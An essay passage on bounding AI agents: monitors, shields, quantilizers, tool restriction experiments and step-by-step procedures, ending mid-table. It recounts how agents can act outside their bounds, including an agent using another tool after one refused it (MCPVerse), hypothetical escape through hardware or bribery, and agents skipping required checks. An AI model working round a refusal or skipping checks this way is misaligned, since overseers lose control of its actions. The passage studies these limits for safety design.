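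*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies Schneider's analysis to agents that call tools. Ray's gate can refuse a single action and let the agent continue, which is closer to how a harness works than ending the run. The gate still enforces only safety properties. It can't ensure that a confirmation eventually follows every payment, because it must either let an irreversible payment through without knowing what comes next or block a payment that would have been confirmed. A system that could hold the payment until the confirmation was ready would be able to enforce the rule.

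Ray's running example is an assistant that handles email and payments under three rules. Transfers to each recipient must stay under a daily cap, the assistant must send nothing after the user revokes its access, and it must never email personal information to someone who isn't on an approved list. A harness can enforce the first two rules by tracking transfers and recording when access is revoked. But recognising personal information takes judgement, and the judge will sometimes be wrong. Ray shows that for any given information, each rate of missed violations comes with a minimum rate of wrongly blocked actions, however the judge uses that information. A rule that depends on such a judge can make violations much rarer, but it isn't an invariant.

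### What a constraint costs the best possible agent

How much usefulness must an agent give up to stay within bounds? A simple inequality gives part of the answer. Let a policy be a complete rule for choosing the next action, given everything that has happened so far. Let Π be the set of all policies, C the policies that respect some constraint, and J(π) the expected task success of policy π. Then

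max J(π) over π in C ≤ max J(π) over π in Π.

The best policy in C is also in Π, so the best policy in Π is at least as good as the best in C. The two are equally good exactly when C contains one of the best policies in Π.

So a constraint can never improve a perfect agent, but it may not make it worse either. If one of the best possible Lisbon trips costs 640 dollars, a perfect agent is just as useful with a 700-dollar limit. This is a problem for the middle version of the inseparability claim, in which every gain in predictability makes an agent less useful. The claim may still be true of most constraints people use, but it isn't logically necessary.

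Real agents don't find the best policy, which is why a constraint can help them. Write J\* for the best possible success rate without the constraint and J\*c for the best possible rate with it. Let g and gc be the amounts by which the actual agent falls short of each. The agent succeeds at a rate of J\* − g without the constraint and J\*c − gc with it. Subtracting the second from the first gives the cost of the constraint:

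cost = (J\* − J\*c) − (g − gc).

The first bracket is how much success a perfect agent would lose under the constraint. The second is how much the constraint narrows the gap between the actual agent and a perfect agent under the same conditions. Suppose a perfect agent would book 95% of trips without a spending rule and 93% with one, while the actual agent books 70% without the rule and 74% with it. The perfect agent loses 2 points, and the actual agent's gap narrows by 6 points, from 25 to 19. The net loss is 2 − 6 = −4 points, so the rule makes the actual agent more successful.

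As agents improve, they make fewer mistakes for constraints to prevent. A rule that helps a weak agent may therefore do nothing for a strong one, or worsen its performance. The loss depends on whether the rule excludes the best solutions, so a well-chosen rule could limit performance very little, however capable the agent becomes.

The inequality assumes that the constraint changes nothing else. If a hotel accepts bookings only from agents with an enforced spending limit, even a perfect agent would do better with the limit, because the limit gives it the option of booking there.

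### Shields

A monitor that checks one step at a time can act too late. If a car is speeding towards a cliff, it is no use waiting for the step that takes it over the edge, because by then no action can save it. Ending the program doesn't help either, since the car keeps moving. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, addressed this for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Their shield is a piece of software that blocks an action if it could lead to a situation with no safe way out. Building one takes four steps:

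1. Write the safety rule as an automaton, a simple machine that tracks whether the run has broken the rule.
2. Write a rough model of the environment, listing what might happen after each action.
3. Treat the two as a game in which the environment chooses what happens and the agent chooses how to act. Find the winning states, from which the agent can obey the rule forever, whatever the environment does.
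4. In each state, allow only the actions that lead to another winning state, whatever happens next.

The software can find the winning states by starting with the set of all states that don't break the rule. It removes any state where every available action might lead outside the set, and repeats this until there are no such states left.

One of their examples is a hot-water tank that must never run dry or reach 100 litres. Once opened, the inlet valve must stay open for at least three seconds, and up to two litres can flow in per second, so opening it could add six litres before it can be closed. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, even though the tank is still within its limits. Below that level, and as long as the tank isn't about to run dry, the agent can look for the pattern of opening and closing that uses the least energy.

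The shield can sit before the agent and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or sit after the agent and replace any unsafe choice. The second arrangement works even on an agent that has finished learning and has no information about the shield. In both cases, Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then cause a violation that no later action could prevent.

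They tested shields on robots in small grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and the submarine game *Seaquest*. The shielded agents never broke the rules and did at least as well as the unshielded ones. In most cases they also learned faster, though in *Seaquest* performance was about the same. This fits the formula above, since an agent that is still learning has a large shortfall to reduce. But some of the gain probably came from extra information, because in the grid worlds a learner could update its estimates for several actions whenever the shield corrected it.

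*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that generates the environment model automatically and computes the shield once, before training. One of its test worlds has an opponent trying to catch the agent. The shield guards against the opponent's worst possible behaviour, so the agent can learn its task without having to learn by trial and error how to escape. Another world has a slippery floor next to lava. The tool calculates the lowest achievable probability of ending up in the lava, and the user chooses a threshold for the shield. When accidents depend partly on chance, a shield may be able to limit their probability without ruling them out.

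The main drawback, as Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge, is that somebody has to supply a model of which actions are unsafe and when. This is manageable for a water tank. But suppose the Lisbon agent is booking a hotel that may charge up to 20 dollars in city tax on arrival. A simple spending limit would allow a booking at 695 dollars, and the tax, which isn't paid through the harness, could then push the total over budget. A shield would block any booking above 680 dollars, but only if its designer knew about the tax and included it in the model.

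### Quantilizers

Monitors and shields need someone to say what must not happen. Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer for cases where nobody can list everything that might go wrong. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she worked, summarises the method in *New paper* (2015). An agent that searches for the highest-scoring plan may find a strange one that scores well only because the score leaves out something important. A quantilizer instead picks at random from the better plans that an ordinary source, such as a person, might produce.

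A quantilizer starts from a base distribution D, which gives each action a probability, such as how likely a person would be to choose it. It ranks the actions by the score it is trying to increase, then keeps the top-ranked actions that together make up a chosen fraction q of D's probability, where q is between 0 and 1. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to its probability under D. With q = 1, it imitates D. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action D might produce.

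The safety guarantee follows from a fact that Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states as a lemma. Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer chooses action a. Actions outside the top share have Q(a) = 0. Those inside have their probability scaled up by 1/q, so that the total is 1 again. (An action on the boundary may get less.) So for every action,

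Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the cost of each action, which may be unknown but is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected cost under Q = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a) = (1/q) × expected cost under D.

With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 100 times that of the base distribution, even if nobody knows which plans are harmful. Suppose a human travel agent might propose any of 10,000 Lisbon plans with equal probability, and one of them leaks the parents' bank details and costs them 20,000 dollars. The human's expected cost is 2 dollars. The quantilizer picks at random from the 100 best-scoring plans. If the leaky plan is among them, the quantilizer picks it with probability 1%, so the expected cost is 200 dollars, exactly 100 times the human's. If the leaky plan has the highest score, a maximizer would choose it every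 time, at a cost of 20,000 dollars.

But this is a bound on an average, and it is only as good as the base distribution. If people would overspend on 1% of trips, the bound for q = 0.01 allows the quantilizer to overspend every time. The lemma also applies to actions that succeed, so the quantilizer can't succeed more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution. If people would solve a problem once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will solve it at most once in 10,000. Making q smaller allows more ingenuity and more harm in the same proportion. So unlike a spending limit, a quantilizer involves something like the trade-off in the middle version of the inseparability claim.

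MIRI also reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, which the lemma may explain. An agent that quantilizes separately at each of ten steps with q = 0.01 could follow some trajectories up to 100¹⁰ times as often as the base distribution would, which makes the bound useless. Ranking whole trajectories instead restores the bound, but requires a base distribution over them.

Carey found that the guarantee also depends on what the score leaves out. It holds if the missing considerations can improve outcomes by only a limited amount, if at all. If they can make outcomes much better as well as worse, the base distribution's hidden benefits may cancel its hidden harms. The distribution would then look harmless on average, but the quantilizer might select mostly the harmful actions.

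Carey tested approximate quantilizers, trained on the better human demonstrations, on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a hopping robot got points for leaning forward, and the agent that maximized these points leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers on all three tasks, judged by what the designer wanted. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two, including a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. *When to use quantilization* suggests that the method works best when some fairly common actions are much better than the average one, and that imitation is usually the better choice otherwise.

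### Permitted actions with harmful results

Limiting what an agent does does not limit what happens as a result. A chess program that makes only legal moves can still lose the game. The Lisbon agent could stay within 700 dollars and still write a message that persuades the parents to pay someone else 5,000. Franco and Gershenson compare a chatbot that leads a person to commit a crime to an agent that passes a dangerous program to an interpreter. The chatbot only sends text, and the person carries out the harmful action.

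Shields partly solve this because the environment model includes consequences, but they cover only the consequences in the model. If the environment does something the model excludes, the method of Alshiekh and colleagues counts the game as won, so the shield's guarantee no longer holds from then on. The model cannot realistically be extended to cover everything a reader might do after receiving a message. In practice, invariants are most reliable for events inside the system, such as payments, deletions and network connections, and much less reliable for what people do next.

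Someone must also be able to state the bound correctly. Schneider's rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if the definition of "send" covers every way the program could send one. A list of permitted actions avoids this difficulty because any action its author forgot is blocked, though the forgotten actions will include some useful ones.

### Strategies nobody imagined

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes agents whose strategies people can't anticipate. Agents covered by Vinge's Principle are unpredictable because they are more intelligent than we are, but a less capable agent can also surprise us if it searches options that people find hard to explore. An agent is strongly uncontainable if it knows facts we don't and can use them to form plans that we wouldn't recognise as successful even if we saw them. For example, someone in the 11th century who wanted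 a cooler house might have understood a plan to run river water over its surfaces, but not a sketch of an air conditioner.

This is a serious problem if the bound is a list of bad strategies, since the dangerous one won't be on the list. It matters less if the bound applies to something every strategy has to pass through. An 11th-century guard with orders to let no objects into the house would have kept out the air conditioner without knowing what it was. A 700-dollar spending limit applies to any plan, however clever, provided every payment goes through the harness.

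That proviso is the difficult part. Arbital points out that even a noughts-and-crosses program that made only legal moves would have options beyond the game if it could use its computer's transistors as a radio and offer a bystander money. Designers can enforce an invariant without imagining the agent's strategies, but they do need to know every way the agent can affect what the invariant covers. The more the agent knows that they don't, the less confident they can be that they have found them all.

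### Creativity that changes the rules

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within an accepted style of thinking, as when a composer writes a new piece in a familiar form. Transformational creativity changes the style itself, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. Geometers did this when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and found that consistent geometries remained.

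Bounded novelty seems to allow only the first two kinds. If all behaviour must come from a set fixed in advance, it is hard to see how an agent could produce something that changes the set.

The answer depends on whether the set contains ideas, as Boden's spaces do, or actions, which a harness limits. An agent allowed to write to only one file could still invent a new geometry. A rule that every proof must use Euclid's assumptions would prevent that discovery, because it limits the ideas themselves. Designers who want transformational creativity should therefore write invariants that limit an agent's effects on the world rather than its ideas.

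In some tasks, certain kinds of novelty necessarily break the rules. A chess player who invents a new way for the knight to move has made an illegal move. A new idea can also make an old bound obsolete. A limit on dollar payments covers less than its author intended once the agent finds that it can pay for hotels with the parents' airline points. People then have to rewrite the rule. An agent can propose the change, but if it can also make it, the rule no longer bounds its behaviour.

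## Does giving an agent fewer actions make it less capable?

The number of tools an agent has is a poor guide to what it can do. An agent whose only tool is a command line can do far more than one with fifty tools for looking up flights. A command line, or shell, runs the text commands that the agent types. The agent can use it to read and delete files, write and run programs, install software and, if the machine is online, contact any website.

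General tools also make it hard to take an ability away. Stein points out that ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, a browser with the user's login details, or a code tool with the right access keys. Similarly, removing the payment tool from the Lisbon agent won't stop it from paying if it still has a browser and the parents' card number.

Agents also increasingly help make tools. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 62% of new tool servers (the programs that offer tools to agents) in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) describes a coding agent that writes its own search and editing tools to suit each problem. A list of tools drawn up beforehand is a poor guide to what such an agent can do.

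"Fewer actions" can therefore mean fewer tools with the same range of effects, or a narrower range of effects. The experimental results are quite different for the two.

### Coding agents and the command line

Software development accounts for 67% of the tools in Stein's data and 90% of downloads, and it is where researchers have tested agents' tools most thoroughly. In 2024 the developers of SWE-agent, a system for fixing bugs, gave a language model purpose-built commands for working with code. The model solved 10.7 percentage points more of the problems with these commands than with an ordinary shell, as Yang, Yu and Desell recount in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026). Many developers concluded that agents needed specialised tools. But mini-SWE-agent, a later system with about 100 lines of code and only a shell, solves more than 74% of SWE-bench Verified,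 a set of 500 real bug reports.

Those two results come from different models and experiments. They show that newer models can do well with a shell, but not whether special tools would still help them. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in the same harness with and without tools for reading, searching and editing files. Both versions had a shell, so removing the other tools barely reduced what the agent could do. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The number after each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

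| Model | SWE-bench, all tools | SWE-bench, shell only | Terminal-Bench, all tools | Terminal-Bench, shell only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2 | 10.2 | 13.5 | 3.4 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0 | 42.4 | 28.1 | 23.6 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8 | 69.4 | 44.9 | 50.6 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 128B | 68.6 | 45.4 | 37.1 | 43.8 |

Limiting the Nemotron models to the shell cut the smallest model's successes by more than half. The largest model did slightly better with the shell alone and cost about half as much per task on SWE-bench. On Terminal-Bench, only the smallest model's drop was statistically significant.

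The smallest model failed mostly because it still called tools that it no longer had. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its shell-only runs ended after such calls.

Mistral had the best SWE-bench score of the four models with all the tools, but its score fell 23 points when it had only the shell. A third of its shell-only runs there ended before it had edited a file, compared with about 1% when it had every tool. On Terminal-Bench, where it already did most of its work through the shell, its score rose without the other tools. Whether a model can do without special tools seems to depend on whether it has learned to do that kind of work through a shell, which even a strong model may not have done.

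Leading commercial agents now seem to have learned to work with a single tool that runs code. Yang and colleagues replaced all the tools in two of them, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with one such tool. They tested each agent three times on 100 bug-fixing tasks and 93 computing tasks. Pass rates stayed within three points, while the change in cost per run ranged from a 25% decrease to a 14% increase, though the increase was statistically uncertain. The restriction on Codex was partly an instruction in its prompt, but Codex used its old editing tool in fewer than 1% of cases.

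Extra tools can make an agent more repeatable, at least when they only repackage what it could already do. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026) compared six interfaces with nearly the same capabilities, running three models ten times on each of 65 bugs. Average success hardly differed between interfaces. But adding simple tools for searching, viewing and editing to a shell raised the chance that nine attempts at the same bug would all succeed. For the weakest model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, it rose from 2.0% to 9.4%, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 25.2% to 28.3%. Xu and colleagues think the tools prevented small slips such as malformed commands and broken edits.

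Agents that operate phones show the same pattern. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), adding four tools to a shell raised the score of GPT-5.3 Codex, the weakest model tested, by 11.8 points in one harness and 14.3 in another. No other combination of model and harness changed by more than 1.4 points. The improvement came partly because the tools handled quotation marks, which the model often got wrong when it wrote shell commands itself.

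### Vercel's five questions

People often cite d0, an agent at the software company Vercel, as proof that fewer tools are better. It answers employees' questions about company data by writing database queries. According to ZenML's *Simplifying Text-to-SQL Agents by Removing 80% of Tools* (2025), Vercel replaced 18 specialised tools with a single shell, and the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%. It also became 3.5 times as fast and used 37% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write).

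The original account, Qu's *We Removed 80% of Our Agent's Tools*, is based on a test of five questions. The old agent answered four and the new one answered all five. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time will get five out of five in about a third of such tests, so the difference in success could easily be luck. The gain in speed is harder to dismiss, but Vercel also removed much of the old agent's code and elaborate prompting, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from having fewer tools.

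d0's range of actions didn't shrink either, because the shell let it do many things that its 18 tools didn't. Vercel kept it safe with a separate limit, giving it read-only access to the data warehouse.

*Testing if "bash is all you need"* describes a follow-up test that Vercel ran with Braintrust, a company that makes software for evaluating AI. The results were less favourable to the shell. Database queries were more direct and used fewer tokens for neatly structured data, while the shell was better for exploring files and checking results. The teams also had to correct five expected answers that were wrong or ambiguous, and that many errors could have affected every question in the original test.

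### How many tools should an agent see?

An agent usually reads a description of every tool before it starts work, and these descriptions can be long. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites a set of 58 tools whose descriptions took up about 55,000 tokens. A tool can also hurt an agent's performance even when the agent doesn't use it. In *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026), six models answered 98.2% of 500 questions when they had no tools, but only 63.5% when they had a related but unnecessary tool. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. Adding a one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope recovered up to 45.6 percentage points, so developers can avoid much of this loss without removing the tool.

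Hiding tools from an agent can also hide the one it needs. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6. When software showed the model only the tool that the software ranked most relevant, that tool was the right one 65.0% of the time. When the software showed five tools, the model sometimes picked the wrong one, but it still chose the right one 73.3% of the time.

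*MCPVerse* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested much larger numbers of tools. It gave models 250 tasks, first with only the tools each task needed, then with more than 220 tools, and finally with more than 550. At the first increase, DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 46.8% to 32.2%, Claude Sonnet 4's stayed at about 62%, and that of a 2025 version of Qwen3-235B rose from 44.8% to 53.2%. With more than 550 tools, Claude fell to 44.2% and Qwen to 31.6%. GPT-5 did much worse at the first increase, but this is weak evidence about the model, because its software interface accepted only 128 tools and the researchers had to paste the tool descriptions into its prompt instead.

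Extra tools helped some models by giving them other ways to finish a task. In one case, Claude supplied the wrong kind of value for an authorisation field and the data tool refused its request. Claude gave up when it had only the minimal set of tools, but with the larger set it fetched the data using a different tool and completed the task. Lei and colleagues call this "hacking" behaviour, and nobody had planned that route. As we would expect from Ashby's law, the agent with more responses overcame a disturbance that defeated the agent with fewer. The case also shows why a larger action space worries people, since the agent could still get the data after one tool had refused.

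The right number of tools depends on the agent, because training affects whether a model can use a large set. *TimeART* (2026) tested models on questions about data that changes over time. When the number of tools grew from 5 to 21, an 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 43.5% to 40.3%, while the score of a model trained on what the tools could do rose from 48.5% to 57.1%.

### Taking away effects

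Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on two sets of office tasks, one simulating a software company and the other covering banking, consulting and law. They ran each model both with a fixed catalogue of tools and with the same catalogue plus a shell. Here are the percentages of tasks each agent fully solved.

| Work and model | Catalogue and shell | Catalogue only | Loss |
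|---|---|---|---|
| Software company, Opus 4.8 | 50.0 | 24.1 | 25.9 |
| Software company, GPT-5.5 | 47.7 | 25.3 | 22.4 |
| Professional analysis, Opus 4.8 | 29.8 | 24.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional analysis, GPT-5.5 | 29.6 | 23.3 | 6.3 |

These are strong models, and they succeeded about half as often at the software company. But removing the catalogue and keeping the shell made almost no difference.

A shell can do things that the catalogue can't, but it also lets an agent combine many steps in one command. To separate these two advantages, Mak and colleagues let the agents write programs that could call only tools from the catalogue. At the software company, this recovered about 6 of the 26 points that Opus had lost and none of the 22 that GPT-5.5 had lost. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from actions that the catalogue didn't offer. I am cautious about that conclusion because about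 a third of the program calls failed, and the researchers had written the software company's 60-tool catalogue themselves. A better catalogue might have reduced the loss.

Sometimes a narrow set of tools is enough in principle, but the agent isn't good at using it. *InData* (K, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions about spreadsheets. To protect sensitive data, the models could use only 100 fixed tools, which never returned whole tables. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, got 97.3% of the easy questions right with these tools and 98.8% when it could write its own Python code. On hard questions, which often took more than 15 tool calls, it got 69.6% with the tools and 94.0% with Python. The comparison favours Python, because the test included only questions that several models could solve with code.

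K and colleagues also found that at least 85.1% of the hard questions could be solved with the tools, since one of two models solved them after seeing a hint. A perfect agent would therefore lose at most 14.9 points under this restriction. The actual agent lost 24.4 points, so at least 9.5 of them came from its difficulty with long chains of tool calls, which better models could overcome.

Human results show how much better agents could do with the tools they already have. In *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), three volunteers worked through 47 office and finance tasks with the same 300 or so tools as the agents. The volunteers succeeded 93.6% of the time, compared with 55.3% for the best model.

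Removing a tool may also hurt stronger models more when the tool does something they can't do themselves. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) tested models on chemistry questions with and without a simulator. The simulator raised Claude Opus's score by 41.5 points and GPT-5.1's by 15.0, compared with each model's better score without it. Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 17 points lower with the simulator, mainly because it often failed to give any answer.

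Even within one job, the value of a tool depends on what it does. *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (2026) studied agents that find faults in software systems. Ready-made tools helped the three weaker models locate faults, but didn't help the strongest, which could search well by itself. Tools that analysed the evidence helped all four identify the type of fault, and the gain grew from 4.3 points for the weakest model to 23.0 for the strongest.

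### Illegal moves and strict formats

Some actions can never help. A program learning chess by trial and error gives each move a probability. Masking sets the probability of every illegal move to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to one again. If p(a) is the original probability of move *a* and L is the total probability of all the legal moves, each legal move gets

p(a)/L.

If an agent puts 20% of its probability on illegal moves, removing those moves raises a legal move's probability from 40% to 0.4/0.8 = 50%. A perfect player still plays just as well, because the best policy never relied on illegal moves, and a learner no longer wastes games discovering the rules.

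A harness can do something similar for agents by hiding tools that make no sense yet. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) describes such premature tools, including one for updating a calendar event before the agent knows which event to update. The Lisbon agent's harness could hide the cancellation tool until there is a booking to cancel. This is safer than deleting the tool, because the agent still gets it when needed.

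Developers also mask the text that a model writes. They use a grammar, which defines exactly which texts are valid, for example every correctly formed tool call. As the model writes, software works out which tokens could come next in a valid text and gives all the others a probability of zero. The finished call can still name the wrong hotel, but it can't have a missing bracket or name a tool that doesn't exist, the error that ended so many of the smallest Nemotron model's runs.

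A strict format can do harm if it leaves no room for reasoning. Suppose the Lisbon agent must say whether a trip fits the budget, and the grammar allows only "yes" or "no". Without the grammar, the model would start by adding up the prices 90% of the time, with "yes" 6% of the time, and with "no" 4% of the time. Masking rules out the sum, which raises "yes" to 60% and "no" to 40%. The answer will always fit the format, but the model gives it without first adding up the prices, so it is little more than a guess.

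Researchers have disagreed about how common this problem is. In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam, Wu and colleagues found that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in a fixed format, and that stricter formats generally did more damage. The company .txt, which sells software for structured output, replied that the comparison had used poorer prompts for the structured answers. When it repeated some of the tests with better-matched prompts, the structured answers did at least as well. The company had a commercial interest in this result, but its criticism was reasonable because a badly designed format can make a model answer before it has reasoned.

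Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) partly settled the dispute with a method called CRANE. They proved that a grammar that permits only final answers can reduce the range of problems a model can solve, and that adding rules that allow reasoning can restore it. CRANE lets the model write freely until it produces an opening marker, enforces the grammar until a closing marker, and then lets it write freely again. On tests of symbolic mathematics and logic, it beat both fully constrained and unconstrained writing by up to 10 percentage points. So an agent can reason freely while a grammar fixes the form of its tool calls, and do better than if all or none of its output were constrained.

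### Which actions can an agent lose?

Removing an action does little harm to an agent's capability if the agent has another way to get the same effect and knows how to use it. Removing an action that could never have worked does no harm, and may prevent mistakes. An agent becomes much less capable when it loses the only way to produce an effect the task needs, and using a more capable model doesn't prevent this.

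Many of the removals that barely reduce an agent's capability don't make it much more predictable either. A coding agent with only a shell can still do nearly everything it could before, so removing its other tools adds no new invariant and may even eliminate some. In Fan and colleagues' harness, the editing tools blocked the agent from overwriting a file it hadn't read, and the shell-only version lacked that check. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents, makes a similar point about commercial products, whose extra machinery has benefits that test scores don't reflect, such as preventing destructive actions.

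The best restrictions prevent dangerous effects that the task doesn't require. Vercel's agent answers questions about data without needing to change it, and read-only access guarantees that it can't change the data through that connection. This invariant barely reduces the agent's usefulness, which counts against the middle version of the inseparability claim.

Such removals are harder to find for open-ended work, because nobody knows beforehand everything a task will need. In Lei and colleagues' test, Claude got round the refusal with a tool that wasn't on the list of tools people thought the task required. Removing that tool as unnecessary would have prevented the workaround, and Claude would have failed the task.

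## What is lost when the procedure is fixed in advance?

A developer has to know roughly what a task involves to choose an agent's tools, but to write a fixed procedure they also have to know the steps and their order. A procedure for the Lisbon trip might be to find the cheapest Friday flights, find a hotel, check the total and book. An agent that follows it is easy to predict. But if the Friday fares use up most of the budget, the agent won't check Thursday fares, because nobody wrote a step for that.

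Many businesses follow written procedures, often because a regulator wants proof that every check took place. Researchers have therefore tested what happens when agents have to follow them too.

### One step at a time

*One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) compares two ways of giving an agent the same business procedure. In the first, the agent gets the whole procedure in its prompt and works through it alone. In the second, a server releases one step, and the agent must carry it out and report the result before the server releases the next. An agent with the whole procedure can reorder steps or go back to correct a mistake, while an agent that gets one step at a time can't see what is coming.

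The researchers ran 15,475 trials with four open-weight models, which anyone can download, in 13 business domains, including patient intake, order fulfilment and fraud detection. Most of the results exclude the video annotation domain because its procedure branches too widely for the measure of whether an agent followed it.

That measure compares the tools the agent called with the tools the task calls for. If C is the first set and N the second, the agent's coverage is

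|C ∩ N| / |N|,

and a run counts as following the procedure if its coverage is at least one half. An answer is "grounded" if it is correct and the run followed the procedure. Raw accuracy counts every correct answer, however the agent reached it. The changes in the last two columns are in percentage points.

| Model | Followed procedure, whole text | Followed procedure, one step at a time | Change in grounded answers | Change in raw accuracy |
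|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% | 95% | +6.5 | +2.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% | 97% | +0.4 | −2.5 |
| GLM 5 | 92% | 99% | −2.9 | −4.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% | 99% | −1.7 | −3.8 |

Ministral, by far the smallest model, had the most to gain from short instructions because it often failed to work out a long procedure from the text. It gave more grounded answers, but its rise in raw accuracy could be due to chance, which suggests that many of the new grounded answers replaced correct answers it used to reach by shortcuts. The three more capable models all lost raw accuracy. DeepSeek lost only shortcut answers. GLM 5 and Kimi also gave slightly fewer grounded answers, though Kimi's drop in these could be due to chance.

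Requiring a run to call at least half of the expected tools is a lenient standard, and it ignores the order of the calls and whether the agent used the results. When Schabert and Peters required every expected tool, the share of runs that followed the procedure fell under step-by-step delivery, from 87% to 84% for GLM 5 and from 89% to 83% for Kimi. They don't trust this stricter measure either, because nobody has listed which tools each task really needs.

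The server also does not guarantee that a step took place. It moves on when the agent reports a result, which the agent can do without having called the tool. To make the procedure an invariant, the harness would have to withhold each step until it had recorded the tool call for the previous one.

Repeatability improved less than adherence. The share of runs that used the most common sequence of tools rose from 65% to 78% for DeepSeek and from 70% to 77% for GLM 5, but the gains for the other two models could be due to chance, and Ministral used more distinct sequences than before. Step-by-step delivery also cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much, because the model had to process the growing conversation again at every step.

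### Right answers by the wrong route

One of the domains involves background checks on businesses. When the agents had the whole procedure, between 31% and 49% of each model's correct answers came from runs that called fewer than half of the expected tools. When they got one step at a time, this share fell to 8% for Ministral and zero for the other models.

However, the number of correct answers also fell. DeepSeek got 73 of the 90 cases right with the whole text but only 35 with one step at a time. Its grounded answers only fell from 37 to 35, so the grounded score doesn't reflect the loss of about half its correct answers. A bank that has to prove it made the checks couldn't have used the missing answers, but someone who only wants to know which businesses are suspicious would be much worse off.

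If shortcuts give the right answer more often than the official checks do, there may be something wrong with the checks. Schabert and Peters found an example in a fourteenth domain, package inspection, which they excluded for this reason. A simulated barcode tool contradicted the expected answers in 62 of 150 cases, so an agent that trusted it could score at most 58.7%. DeepSeek scored 45% when it got one step at a time and 57% when it had the whole text. It did better with the whole text because it skipped the faulty tool and read the barcode result from the task's input data. An agent that is free to skip steps can work around a mistake like this, but it can also skip a check that matters, and you couldn't tell from its score which it had done.

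An agent that faithfully follows a procedure repeats any mistakes its author made. In a pilot of the customer-service tasks, the rule for escalating a complaint came before the rule for closing a resolved one, so agents escalated complaints that they should have closed. Step-by-step delivery lowered accuracy by 14 points. The records of each step showed where the runs went wrong, another agent reordered the rules in under a minute, and the loss shrank to 4 points. Schabert and Peters made such corrections only from the step-by-step records, and on the same tasks they later used for the main test, so their results may overstate the benefits of step-by-step delivery.

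Writing the procedure clearly had a larger effect than controlling the order of its steps. In a separate test, Schabert and Peters rewrote informal procedures to name the exact tool for each step, state every threshold, and mark which actions were required and which were only recommended. DeepSeek's raw accuracy rose from 61% to 83%, even though it received the whole procedure at once and nothing forced it to follow it.

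### Procedures that branch

The averages hide large differences between domains. Step-by-step delivery raised grounded accuracy by 39.8 points in detecting faked web traffic and by 13.3 in patient intake, where some agents given the whole text had often failed to follow it. But step-by-step delivery lowered grounded accuracy by 21.6 points in video classification and by 14.0 in one of two tests on referral-scheme abuse. The procedures for these last two tasks are decision trees, in which the right next step depends on what the agent has found so far.

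Schabert and Peters blame the lack of lookahead. Suppose the second step of the Lisbon procedure is to choose a flight, and the fifth includes a rule that guests at hotels outside the centre must arrive before 8 p.m. An agent that has read the whole procedure can choose an early flight, but one that gets a single step at a time may find out about the rule only after paying for a late flight.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. Customer service and email sorting also branch, but they lost only about 3.5 points each. A useful third condition would show the agent the whole procedure while the server still controlled the order. If the problem is that the agent can't see later steps, this should recover most of the loss.

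A harness can also handle the branches itself by choosing the next step based on the results so far. *STAGE* (2026) describes a design in which developers approve and freeze a graph of steps before the agent starts, and the harness controls the route through it. But someone still has to specify every branch in advance. If each of five steps has three possible outcomes, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible histories, and the procedure needs a suitable response for each. Many histories can share a response, which keeps the work manageable for familiar jobs, but not for open-ended ones.

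### A plan in different words

*Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (Dhage, 2026) measures repeatability more directly. Dhage had two small models calculate expected losses on 12 loans and classify ten clauses of a contract. Both tasks always take the same four steps: loading the data, validating it, calculating or classifying, and writing a report. Each model did each task 100 times under each condition.

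The first harness allowed only one tool at each step, checked the result before moving on, and retried failed steps a limited number of times. The second also checked the agent's plan before the agent could use any tools. The table gives the share of runs whose complete record exactly matched the most common one.

| Task and model | No harness | First harness | Harness with plan check |
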